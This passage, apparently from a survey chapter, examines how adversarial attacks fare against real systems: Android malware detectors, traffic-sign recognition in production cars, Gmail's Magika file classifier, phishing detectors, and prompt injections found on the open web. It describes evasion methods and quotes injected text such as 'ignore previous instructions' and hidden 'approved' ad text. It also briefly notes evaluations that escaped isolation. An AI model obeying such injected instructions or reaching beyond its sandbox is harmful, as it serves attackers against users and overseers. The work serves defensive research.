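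These losses multiply. If 90 percent of the altered files fool the model, half of those still work, and 60 percent of the working ones get past the other checks, the attack succeeds 27 percent of the time. Testing the model alone would give a success rate of 90 percent. The product's other parts can also help an attacker, because one of them may be easier to fool than the model.

### Real files and the numbers a model sees

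*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two places where an attacker can make changes. The problem space contains real objects, such as Android apps, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an app $z$ into a list $x = \varphi(z)$. For the malware detector Drebin, each entry is 1 if the app has a particular feature, such as permission to send text messages or a certain web address in its code, and 0 if it doesn't.

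A feature-space attack searches for a change $\delta$ to an input's feature vector $x$ that makes the model classify $x + \delta$ as harmless. For images, $x + \delta$ is already a picture the attacker can use, but for software the attacker still has to build a working app with those features, which is often impossible. For example, if malware makes money by texting premium-rate phone numbers, changing the feature for permission to send texts from 1 to 0 means removing that permission, and the malware stops working.

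Even a possible change usually brings others with it. To add one web address, an attacker might copy a piece of a harmless app that contains it, and that piece depends on other code. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. If $z'$ is the finished app and $\eta$ stands for the side effects, the model receives

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Suppose a detector flags any app with a score above zero and gives the malware a score of 1.2. Adding two features lowers the score by 1.5, to −0.3, which is low enough to evade the detector in theory. If the side effects of adding those features to the real app raise the score by 0.5, the app scores 0.2 and the detector catches it. Side effects can also lower the score, but the attacker has to build the app to find out which happens.

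Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

- Which changes the attacker can make automatically, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Which behaviour the altered object must keep, and which tests check this.
- Whether the object would look genuine to a person who examined it.
- Which preprocessing the attack must survive. Some earlier attacks added permissions that the app never used, and a simple program could detect and ignore those.

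Their own attack copied code from harmless apps into malware, in places where it would never run. In tests using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both Drebin and a hardened version of Drebin. Each modified app took a few minutes to make on average.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) dispute in *DroidBreaker* how many such apps would still work. They argue that copying large pieces of code often produces apps that can't be built or that crash, and that earlier tests were too weak to detect this. Many of those tests checked only whether the app would install and open. Malware often does its damage in the background, so an app can open normally even if the attack has broken the part that steals data. Scano and colleagues run the original and altered apps and compare their logs and their calls to Android's programming interfaces. This test is stricter, but it covers only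 the behaviour it triggers.

They also propose a rival attack, which makes smaller changes and roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many commercial scanners. This is good evidence that the attack affects real products, but an attacker can't tell from it whether the attack will work on a particular victim, whose scanner may still detect the file.

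Some researchers still work entirely in the feature space. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect network intrusions. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and let it edit the features directly. They call such access highly unrealistic in deployment, and argue that a design that survives this attacker should do even better against a real one.

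That argument fails because a real attacker has options that the simulated attacker lacks. The simulated attacker must stay within a perturbation budget, which a real one can ignore. Someone who can make a connection last ten times as long without spoiling the attack has no reason to stop at a small change. The feature-space test therefore allows some changes that a real attacker can't make and excludes some that a real attacker can.

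### Does a missed stop sign make a car drive on?

Researchers have printed patterns on stop signs that make image models miss the signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a self-driving car would then fail to stop. They took three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and printed full-size signs for four detection models. They filmed each sign from the driver's side of the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often the model detected it in each distance range. Then they fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking objects, planning and braking.

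The attacks hid the sign in 5 to 71 percent of frames, averaged over the distance ranges. Yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

The average was misleading because it gave equal weight to distances where the attack made no difference. The 71 percent figure is for RP2 against a model called YOLO v2, which never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaged over the same ranges, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign in about 66 percent of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

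The car has to detect the sign while it can still brake in time. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres from the sign altered with SIB, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90 percent of frames.

The car also doesn't forget a sign as soon as one frame misses it. A tracker combines detections over time. With the settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60 percent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that six particular frames all miss it is

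$$0.6^6 \approx 0.047.$$

A tracker from one research paper loses the sign only after 40 misses in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. An attack can therefore succeed on most single images and still have no effect on the car. The simulator treated each frame as independent, though. Consecutive frames look alike, so real misses probably come in runs, and a real tracker may lose the sign more often than the simulated one did.

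The zero-violation result also depended on the car's settings. In a later test at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues used gentler braking, which makes the car start slowing earlier and so leaves it less time to detect the sign. The unmodified FTE attack, which caused no violations with harder braking, then caused them in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with those of another system, Autoware.

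They then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. The new versions concentrated on distances between the point where the car can first detect the sign and the point where it must brake. They also accounted for how large the sign looks during a real approach, whereas earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in a camera of focal length $f$ with a width of $s = Lf/D$. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which it appears at about size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign looks small for much longer than it looks large.

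Wang and colleagues tested the new attacks in six combinations of attack, model and speed, leaving out those in which the car sometimes ran an unaltered stop sign. The violation rate rose from zero to between 10 and 100 percent, averaging about 72 percent. The rest of the car's software had defeated the original attacks by accident, and an attacker who accounted for that software could overcome much of the protection.

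### Four production cars

Ningfei Wang also led a test on real cars, which the team presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, from leading brands in the United States. They drove the cars towards altered stop signs and 25 mile-per-hour signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign to the driver when it should have.

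Outsiders can't read the models inside these cars, so the researchers used transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares an input on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. The researchers prepared three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on two public models each. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one car did both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign.

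Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67 percent) worked, and both involved stop signs and the same car. Those two succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The papers that proposed the attacks had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6 percent. FTE had the highest reported rate (89.8 percent) but fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9 percent) and fooled one of them in all three runs.

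The gap between 6.67 and 51.6 percent is partly due to the earlier papers mostly counting single images, while the test on cars counted whole approaches to a sign. Three runs are also very few. An attack that works 63 percent of the time would fail three times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so any one of the 28 failures could be an attack that often works. Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate significance for a single combination because its results don't vary, but they could have calculated an exact confidence interval, which would have been very wide.

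None of the attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the attacks' designers. On the original test models, the rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the designers had reported, or more often. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

### How memory changes the odds

One possible explanation is that the cars store the signs they detect. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars always behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three kept it until they passed the sign's position.

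Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If the approach contains $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability $x$, the success rates per approach are

$$\text{hiding} = x^m, \qquad \text{faking} = 1 - (1-x)^m.$$

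With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and faking about 97 percent. An average over single images would give 50 percent for both.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula with a separate rate for each distance range. They applied it to attacks prepared with full knowledge of an academic model.

| Attack | Images in which it hid the sign | Estimated approaches in which it hid the sign throughout |
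|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates assume that success at one moment doesn't affect success at the next. If the attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, hiding is easier than the last column suggests.

The formula also suggests that the car park made hiding unusually hard. The cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, so a sign visible from 45 metres away stayed in view for about 20 seconds, compared with about four seconds at 25 miles per hour. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding it in each second, hiding succeeds on 12 percent of approaches at the lower speed and 66 percent at the higher one. The attacks might therefore do better on an ordinary street, although a moving car brings other difficulties, such as blurred images.

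Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. One car showed no sign of it but still resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled did have a memory. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see what each model detects from frame to frame, which the dashboard doesn't show.

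Attacks that fake signs have done much better on real cars, as the formula predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a success rate of 97 percent, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 kilometre-per-hour limit or children-crossing warning. The researchers moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, so that one success couldn't count several times. But an attacker could also put up an ordinary 5 kilometre-per-hour sign, so the attack adds a new danger mainly if people don't recognise its signs as signs.

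In all these tests on real cars, an attack counted as successful if a display showed the wrong symbol or failed to show one. Whether anyone would be harmed depends on how much the driver or the car's driving software relies on that symbol.

### A malware detector in Gmail

A laboratory method carried over much better to Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail scans attachments. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first compares the file with known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of a file.

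An attacker who can make Magika send a PDF somewhere else doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail used exactly the same parameters. Full white-box access is often an unrealistic assumption, but here anyone could get it by downloading the model. The researchers chose which bytes to change by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack on language models described earlier.

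The researchers first ignored whether the files would still work. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 percent. They then tested seven common file types in the problem space, changing only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments in a PDF. This raised the number of bytes needed for a 90 percent success rate to 13. The attack became only a little harder because most file formats have plenty of room for harmless changes.

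The 90 percent is the success rate against Magika, not against Gmail. The researchers tested the full attack on Gmail with one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners didn't detect it. Gmail seemed to send any file with a ".pdf" extension straight to the PDF scanner, so they removed the extension. They also altered the file to fool older programs that identify file types. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it opened correctly on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. This proves that Gmail's scanning could be bypassed, but one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Some victims would also be unable or unwilling to open a file without an extension.

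The attackers had several advantages here that were absent on the car park roof. They had the exact model, and the file reached it unchanged, unaffected by a camera, weather or changing distance. Magika also classified the file only once, so a single mistake was enough. In their 2026 attacks on commercial image-reading models, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues had to rely on attacks transferring from public models, but they could also send their images directly to the target.

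### Making the public copy less useful

Even if Google stopped publishing Magika, an attacker could train a substitute. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a private version that would resist attacks developed on public or home-made copies.

Retraining the same design from a different random starting point gave a little protection. An attack that changed 10 bytes to fool one copy also fooled another 35 percent of the time. But attackers succeeded much more often when they trained many copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing the network's design, or which parts of the file it reads, failed for the same reason. When a model read secret parts of the file, attackers who trained enough copies still fooled it more than 90 percent of the time.

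Adversarial training worked only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training allowed for. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99 to 97 percent when the training allowed for 10 changed bytes, and to below 90 percent when it allowed for 15. A service that handles billions of emails a day can't easily accept that many errors.

The version that Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard cipher, before the network reads them. The network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. A small change to the file therefore changes the network's input in a way that depends on the key. The researchers simulated an attacker who knows the method but not the key and trains 512 copies of the network with other keys. This attacker succeeded 20 percent of the time by changing 50 bytes. The scrambling takes less than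 a microsecond per file, but using more rounds made the network much less accurate.

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, although Google would have to retrain the network to replace a leaked key.

An attacker can usually change the 50 bytes, because most common file formats leave room to alter more than 1,000 bytes near the start. The researchers also found that the new version can fail when an attacker changes many bytes, even at random. An attacker who can send test files to the deployed system and see the results also does better than one who relies on copies. The defense mainly removes the advantage of having the public model. The same team designed the defense and attacked it, so an independent attempt to break it would be valuable.

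### Few products and short-lived results

Field tests take a long time, and each covers few cases. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each sign, and 30 runs would have taken more than ten hours, during which the light would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of five brands to get this figure, although they tested only four cars, and assumed that every car of a brand uses the same system as the one they tested. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it lowers the share to about 19 percent.

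Companies also influence what researchers can test and publish. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers to list five possible car models without saying which four they had tested, so another team trying to repeat the experiment wouldn't know which car was vulnerable. Most of the researchers who tested Gmail worked for Google, and the Gmail team gave them permission in advance. This let them test a live system safely and get it fixed, but few outsiders could do the same.

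Without a company's help, researchers have to guess what happens inside a product. Wang and colleagues don't know why one car was so much easier to fool than the others. They suggest its designers may have wanted fewer false alarms, or that it may use an older model. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether a successful attack would work on other products, or whether a slightly different version of a failed attack would have worked.

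Attack results can also go out of date. Google has replaced the version of Magika that was attacked, and the researchers report that none of their attacks still works on Gmail. The maker of the vulnerable car knows about the problem and may have changed its software. Readers can still download the old Magika and check how easily it misidentifies a file, but they can't repeat the test that delivered a malicious PDF through Gmail.

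## Real attackers and the people who face them

Researchers, contestants and company testers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly to find out whether they would work. Criminals and spammers usually attack for money, and can stop looking for better methods once they have one that pays. The evidence about them comes from company records, scans of the web and interviews with defenders.

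Apruzzese and colleagues provide three case studies. Some of the researchers worked at Facebook's parent company or at security firms, so they had access that outsiders lack. The team published the phishing pages and contest data it analysed, but readers cannot check the description of Facebook's system.

### Spam on Facebook

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook has to get past four layers of defense:

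- Automation. Facebook looks for bots and scripts, which also stops attackers from sending large numbers of test posts in a short time.
- Access. Facebook checks whether the user obtained the right to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
- Activity. Spammers differ from ordinary users in how fast they act, what they do and how they connect with other people.
- Application. Models examine the content itself for things like nudity or hate speech.

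Research papers usually attack the content classifiers, which are in the fourth layer, so fooling one is only the attacker's last step. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may lower the number of posts the account can make. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban, a removal, a test to prove the user is human, or no immediate response.

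The four layers are unlikely to miss spam independently. If they did, and each missed 20 percent, only 0.16 percent would get past all four. But someone who steals a genuine account and posts by hand at a normal pace may get past the first three layers, leaving only the content classifier to stop the post. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam gets through, and they warn that a complex system can still have weaknesses.

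### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of over 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These results give no sign that such attacks had become common, though they aren't a direct test of Gartner's forecast, because the database contains only what people chose to report.

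The researchers then looked at the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages. The detector passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. In July 2022 it passed on 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted web domains. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The rest had confused it for other reasons, such as a new company logo missing from its training data.

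The attackers used simple methods that don't require computing a gradient. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other parts of the image on 20. They left out the company name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Other pages had stretched logos, patterned backgrounds or misspelled login words. Some pages combined several tricks, so the counts for all the tactics total 147. Phishers have used tricks like these against text recognition software for decades.

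These pages made the detector uncertain rather than getting past it. A good gradient attack would aim to have the detector confidently classify a page as harmless, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method they used. Screenshots are also a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attackers could say for certain how they made the pages. But the study is good evidence that many phishers rely on simple tricks and that these tricks have some effect.

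### A contest decided by time and expertise

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The pages had to look the same as before, and each detector had to give a phishing probability below 0.1. Teams could send unlimited queries, but the number of queries broke ties between teams with the same number of evasions.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winning attack took 97 percent less effort than the one in fourth place. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated most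 of its queries and so needed little human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues say the winners took eight times as long as the third-placed contestant, but their figures are 84 person-days and 12, which is seven times as long. Even seven times is probably too high, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. They had planned to copy the detectors using many queries, but switched to careful editing by hand when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred.

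The defender's policies determine which of these attacks is most practical. If queries are free and nobody monitors them, an attacker might prefer the fourth team's approach. If the defender blocks anyone who sends more than 400 queries, only the first two approaches would work from a single account.

### Why attackers choose cheap methods

A simple calculation helps explain these choices. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$, each success earns the attacker $G$, and each attempt costs $c$. Developing the method costs $F$, which the attacker spreads over $n$ attempts. The average profit per attempt is then

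$$pG - c - \frac{F}{n}.$$

A hypothetical phisher earns $10 for each success and pays one cent per page. Blurring the logo needs no development and works 5 percent of the time, so it earns an average of 49 cents per page. A gradient-based tool would work 8 percent of the time but cost $20,000 to develop. It would earn an extra 30 cents per page before development costs, so it would pay off only after about 67,000 pages. A small operation would keep blurring logos, even though the tool would succeed more often.

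An attacker's choice between blurring and the tool can change without any advance in research. If the detector improves so that blurring works only 1 percent of the time, the tool becomes worth using after about 29,000 pages. If someone publishes the tool for free, it is worth using immediately. A lack of sophisticated attacks may therefore mean that simple ones still work, and a defender who stops the simple ones may see more sophisticated ones.

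Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in 2022. He wrote that a criminal's main cost is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than finding an altered input that fools a model. Since many other attacks already got past detection, he saw no reason to give priority to attacks that use altered inputs.

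Defenders can make a similar calculation by multiplying an attack's likelihood by the damage it would do and comparing the result with the cost of preventing it. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to estimate costs for both sides, including people's time, but 27 percent of the papers in their audit didn't mention economics. A calculation based only on the attacker's profit can underestimate the risk, because a vandal who deletes a company's files may earn nothing and still cause great damage.

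*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers were behind three of them, and the fourth was a real crime that fits the pattern. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike moving faces. They used a modified phone to feed these images into a facial recognition system, bypassing the camera. They then created false identities for a shell company, which issued fake tax invoices. The system apparently allowed unlimited tries, so they didn't need a more refined method.

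### Instructions hidden on web pages

Prompt injection is much newer than spam, but researchers have begun to measure it on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches. The pages made up about half of an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive. More than half of the matches were harmless, often because they came from pages about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million.

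Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by apparent purpose. An injection can have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Web hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
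| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many people who plant prompt injections on websites are hard to describe as attackers. Site operators placed about 80 percent of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own sites, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content. The most common type was a command to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers. Some people also tried to get AI systems to delete files or databases, recommend a job candidate, or give only positive reviews.

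The techniques were basic. Ninety-nine percent of the injections were simple instructions for the model to abandon its task and do something else, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them. About 87 percent were invisible to human visitors, mostly because they were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked for a summary, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6 percent of runs. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text. For the closed commercial models, it was 0.6 percent across all formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, because models often failed to produce a usable answer when the input was too long. In six runs, a model identified the injection but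 still followed it.

These rates measure how well the models withstand text that people had already posted, not text that someone has tuned against them. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search often succeeded where fixed attacks had failed. The harm also depends on what the AI system can do. A model that adds random numbers to a summary is a nuisance, but a model with access to customers' accounts could do much more damage.

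Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reached similar conclusions from the same public archive. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The researchers found a small number of attempts to steal data, and their example was a website author's experiment. They didn't find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods published in 2025.

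Google also found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase is meaningful. A 32 percent increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the web was "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Google did find an increase, but the traps were rare, at eight pages per million.

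Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes the clearest criminal attempt. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. In December 2025 the team reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Hidden text on the page, meant for any AI system reviewing the advertisement, said that a compliance team had already checked it and repeated the word "approved". Unit 42 describes prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but it knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed ad-checking system.

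Scans of web pages can find attempted attacks but can't show whether they succeeded. Confirming success requires records from the AI system that read the page, and usually only the company running the system has them.

### What nobody sees

Undetected attacks are missing from every count, and sophisticated attacks are probably harder to detect. Suppose criminals make 1,000 simple attacks and 100 sophisticated ones, and defenders notice 90 percent of the simple attacks but only 5 percent of the sophisticated ones. The records then contain 900 simple attacks and 5 sophisticated ones, so sophisticated attacks make up about 0.6 percent of the records even though they are 9 percent of all attacks.

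Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because their search could miss injections that were in other languages, in images, disguised or worded in a new way. It also didn't cover most social media or pages that require a login. A malicious site can show the injection only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler.

Their evidence about how long injections last has another gap. Among the pages with injections in October 2025 that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection in that copy. But this leaves out pages that had an injection a year earlier and no longer had one in October. In January 2026, the researchers revisited injections in the visible structure of pages and found that about a third were gone.

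Future attacks may go beyond anything in even a complete record of past ones. Google notes that AI systems used to be poor targets because they often couldn't carry out malicious instructions reliably, even when an attacker controlled them. More capable systems are worth more to an attacker, which raises $G$ in the formula above. Google also expects criminals to use AI agents to automate their work, which would lower $c$ and $F$. Harm may also occur without a malicious person. In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that security evaluations they had believed to be isolated had reached real organizations.

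### What practitioners worry about

The people who build and protect machine learning systems have generally given these attacks low priority. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond and worried mainly about poisoned training data. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues found many developers who said they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022 and concluded that most didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use, although a third felt insecure about such attacks. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures that same year, the general reaction was "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of participants across these studies in the hundreds.

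These results could mean that practitioners don't understand the risk, or that they understand it and consider it small. Berlin clearly belonged to the second group. Training could help people who don't know about the attacks, but people who have weighed the risk would need better evidence that the attacks happen. Mink and colleagues studied the barriers to adopting defenses in 2023. Their paper's title includes the remark "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", which suggests a third explanation, that the person building the model may regard its security as somebody else's job.

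Eykholt and colleagues cite the 2020 survey first as a sign that industry is concerned about attacks and later as evidence that practitioners are unaware or unconcerned. Both descriptions can be fair, since people may express worry about a threat when asked and still do nothing about it.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examines how security staff use language models. It draws on 25 interviews with people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organization's computers for attacks. Earlier interview studies of AI tools in these centres had 6 to 21 participants. All the interviewees in the 2026 study had already used language models, so it can't show how common such use is. It also can't show how many companies protect their own models.

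Interviews of this size are good for finding out what practitioners think but poor for measuring how common each view is. If one practitioner in ten held some view, researchers who interviewed 25 at random would have a 93 percent chance of meeting at least one who held it. But if five of the 25 held it, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percent. Practitioners can also describe only the attacks they have noticed, so a survey of defenders, like a company's records, leaves out undetected attacks.

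### Realistic attackers or the worst case?

If real attackers mostly use simple tricks, researchers could reasonably test defenses against those rather than an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited time. Critics of the field have asked for more realistic attackers for years, but they disagree about what that means.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defenses against altered images studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. They distinguished five kinds of attacker by what each is free to do. The first can make only changes that nobody can notice, and the second can make any change that preserves the content. The third can send any input that doesn't look suspicious, the fourth can send any input that carries a required payload, such as working malware, and the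 fifth can send anything.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and is trying to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers don't mind obvious changes to the picture as long as they can see the fight, so the streamer can crop it, add a large border or film a television screen. A defense that resists only tiny changes to pixels wouldn't stop any of this. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons to give at least one convincing real situation in which those rules apply.

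The realistic attacker in this example has more freedom than the one in most papers, but the one Eykholt and colleagues describe has less. They criticize a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of a detection model hides improper access to hospital records by requesting more records. By their count, even an attacker with partial knowledge would need about 24,700 entries from a week's access log, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the detector altogether.

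Eykholt and colleagues also want researchers to give defenses credit for slowing an attacker down. Many attacks send many almost identical inputs, which are easy to notice. They tested two attacks on an adversarially trained image classifier: projected gradient descent and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Without monitoring, both attacks eventually succeeded in all 100 trials. With Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with recent ones, projected gradient descent succeeded before detection in 7 trials and Square Attack in 13.

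An attacker can get around this monitoring by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones, so that the earlier queries drop out of the detector's memory. Eykholt and colleagues found that the attack almost always succeeded once the gaps were longer than 35 rounds. With gaps of 50 images, an attack that takes 15 rounds would need about 700 extra queries, which a program can easily send unless the service charges for queries or limits them. An attacker can also send ordinary queries, train a copy of the model on the answers, and develop the attack on the copy. The detector raised no false alarms on three public datasets of images and voice commands, but real users may send the same photo twice, which could trigger one.

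By contrast, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in January 2025 that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent and a single successful theft exposes the data.

Whether he is right depends on what the attacker can gain. If a filter stopped 99 percent of the imaginary phisher's successes, each page would earn half a cent on average and cost one cent, so the phisher would give up. With the same odds and the same filter, someone trying to steal a secret worth a million dollars would still expect to earn about $500 per attempt, and so would have little reason to stop.

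The calculation assumes that the filter still catches 99 percent of attacks after attackers adapt to it. A rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is unlikely to hold up under those conditions, as tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. Once attackers find wording that works, they can reuse it with almost no effort until the defender notices.

Defenders of the worst-case standard also argue that a product may stay in use for years, and its defenses have to withstand whatever attackers learn to do in that time. A defense that relies on attacks taking a lot of effort or computing power loses its value when they no longer do. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. Language model agents have since made it easy to try to break a published image defense, although the agents in early tests usually failed.

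Eykholt and colleagues reply that this standard discourages research, because no designer can prove that every future attack will fail. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defenses at two leading security conferences in 2023. They also cite a defense paper whose reviewer asked for tests with adaptive attacks. The defense's designers had already run such tests and asked how to improve them, but got no answer before the conference rejected the paper. The case is evidence of poor reviewing, but it doesn't show that the defense worked, and Eykholt and colleagues don't claim that it did.

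Much of the dispute disappears if people claim only what their tests show. A company can reasonably use a detector that makes attacks ten times as expensive, provided nobody calls it secure against an attacker who knows how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and for companies with limited budgets to deal with more common threats first.

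### A risk to manage

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it was very possible that nobody would ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the attack with SQL injection, an older one in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

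This argument is about how current language models work, and it doesn't rule out protection by the system around the model. CaMeL provides such protection, but only for tasks the agent can plan in advance. According to The Record, the NCSC mentioned another proposed solution whose designer admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The NCSC recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker can trick into misusing authority the attacker lacks. It calls prompt injection a residual risk that organizations have to manage through how they design, build and operate their systems. They may have to avoid language models for some tasks. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't send messages or open private files gives an attacker much less to gain, even if every injection succeeds.

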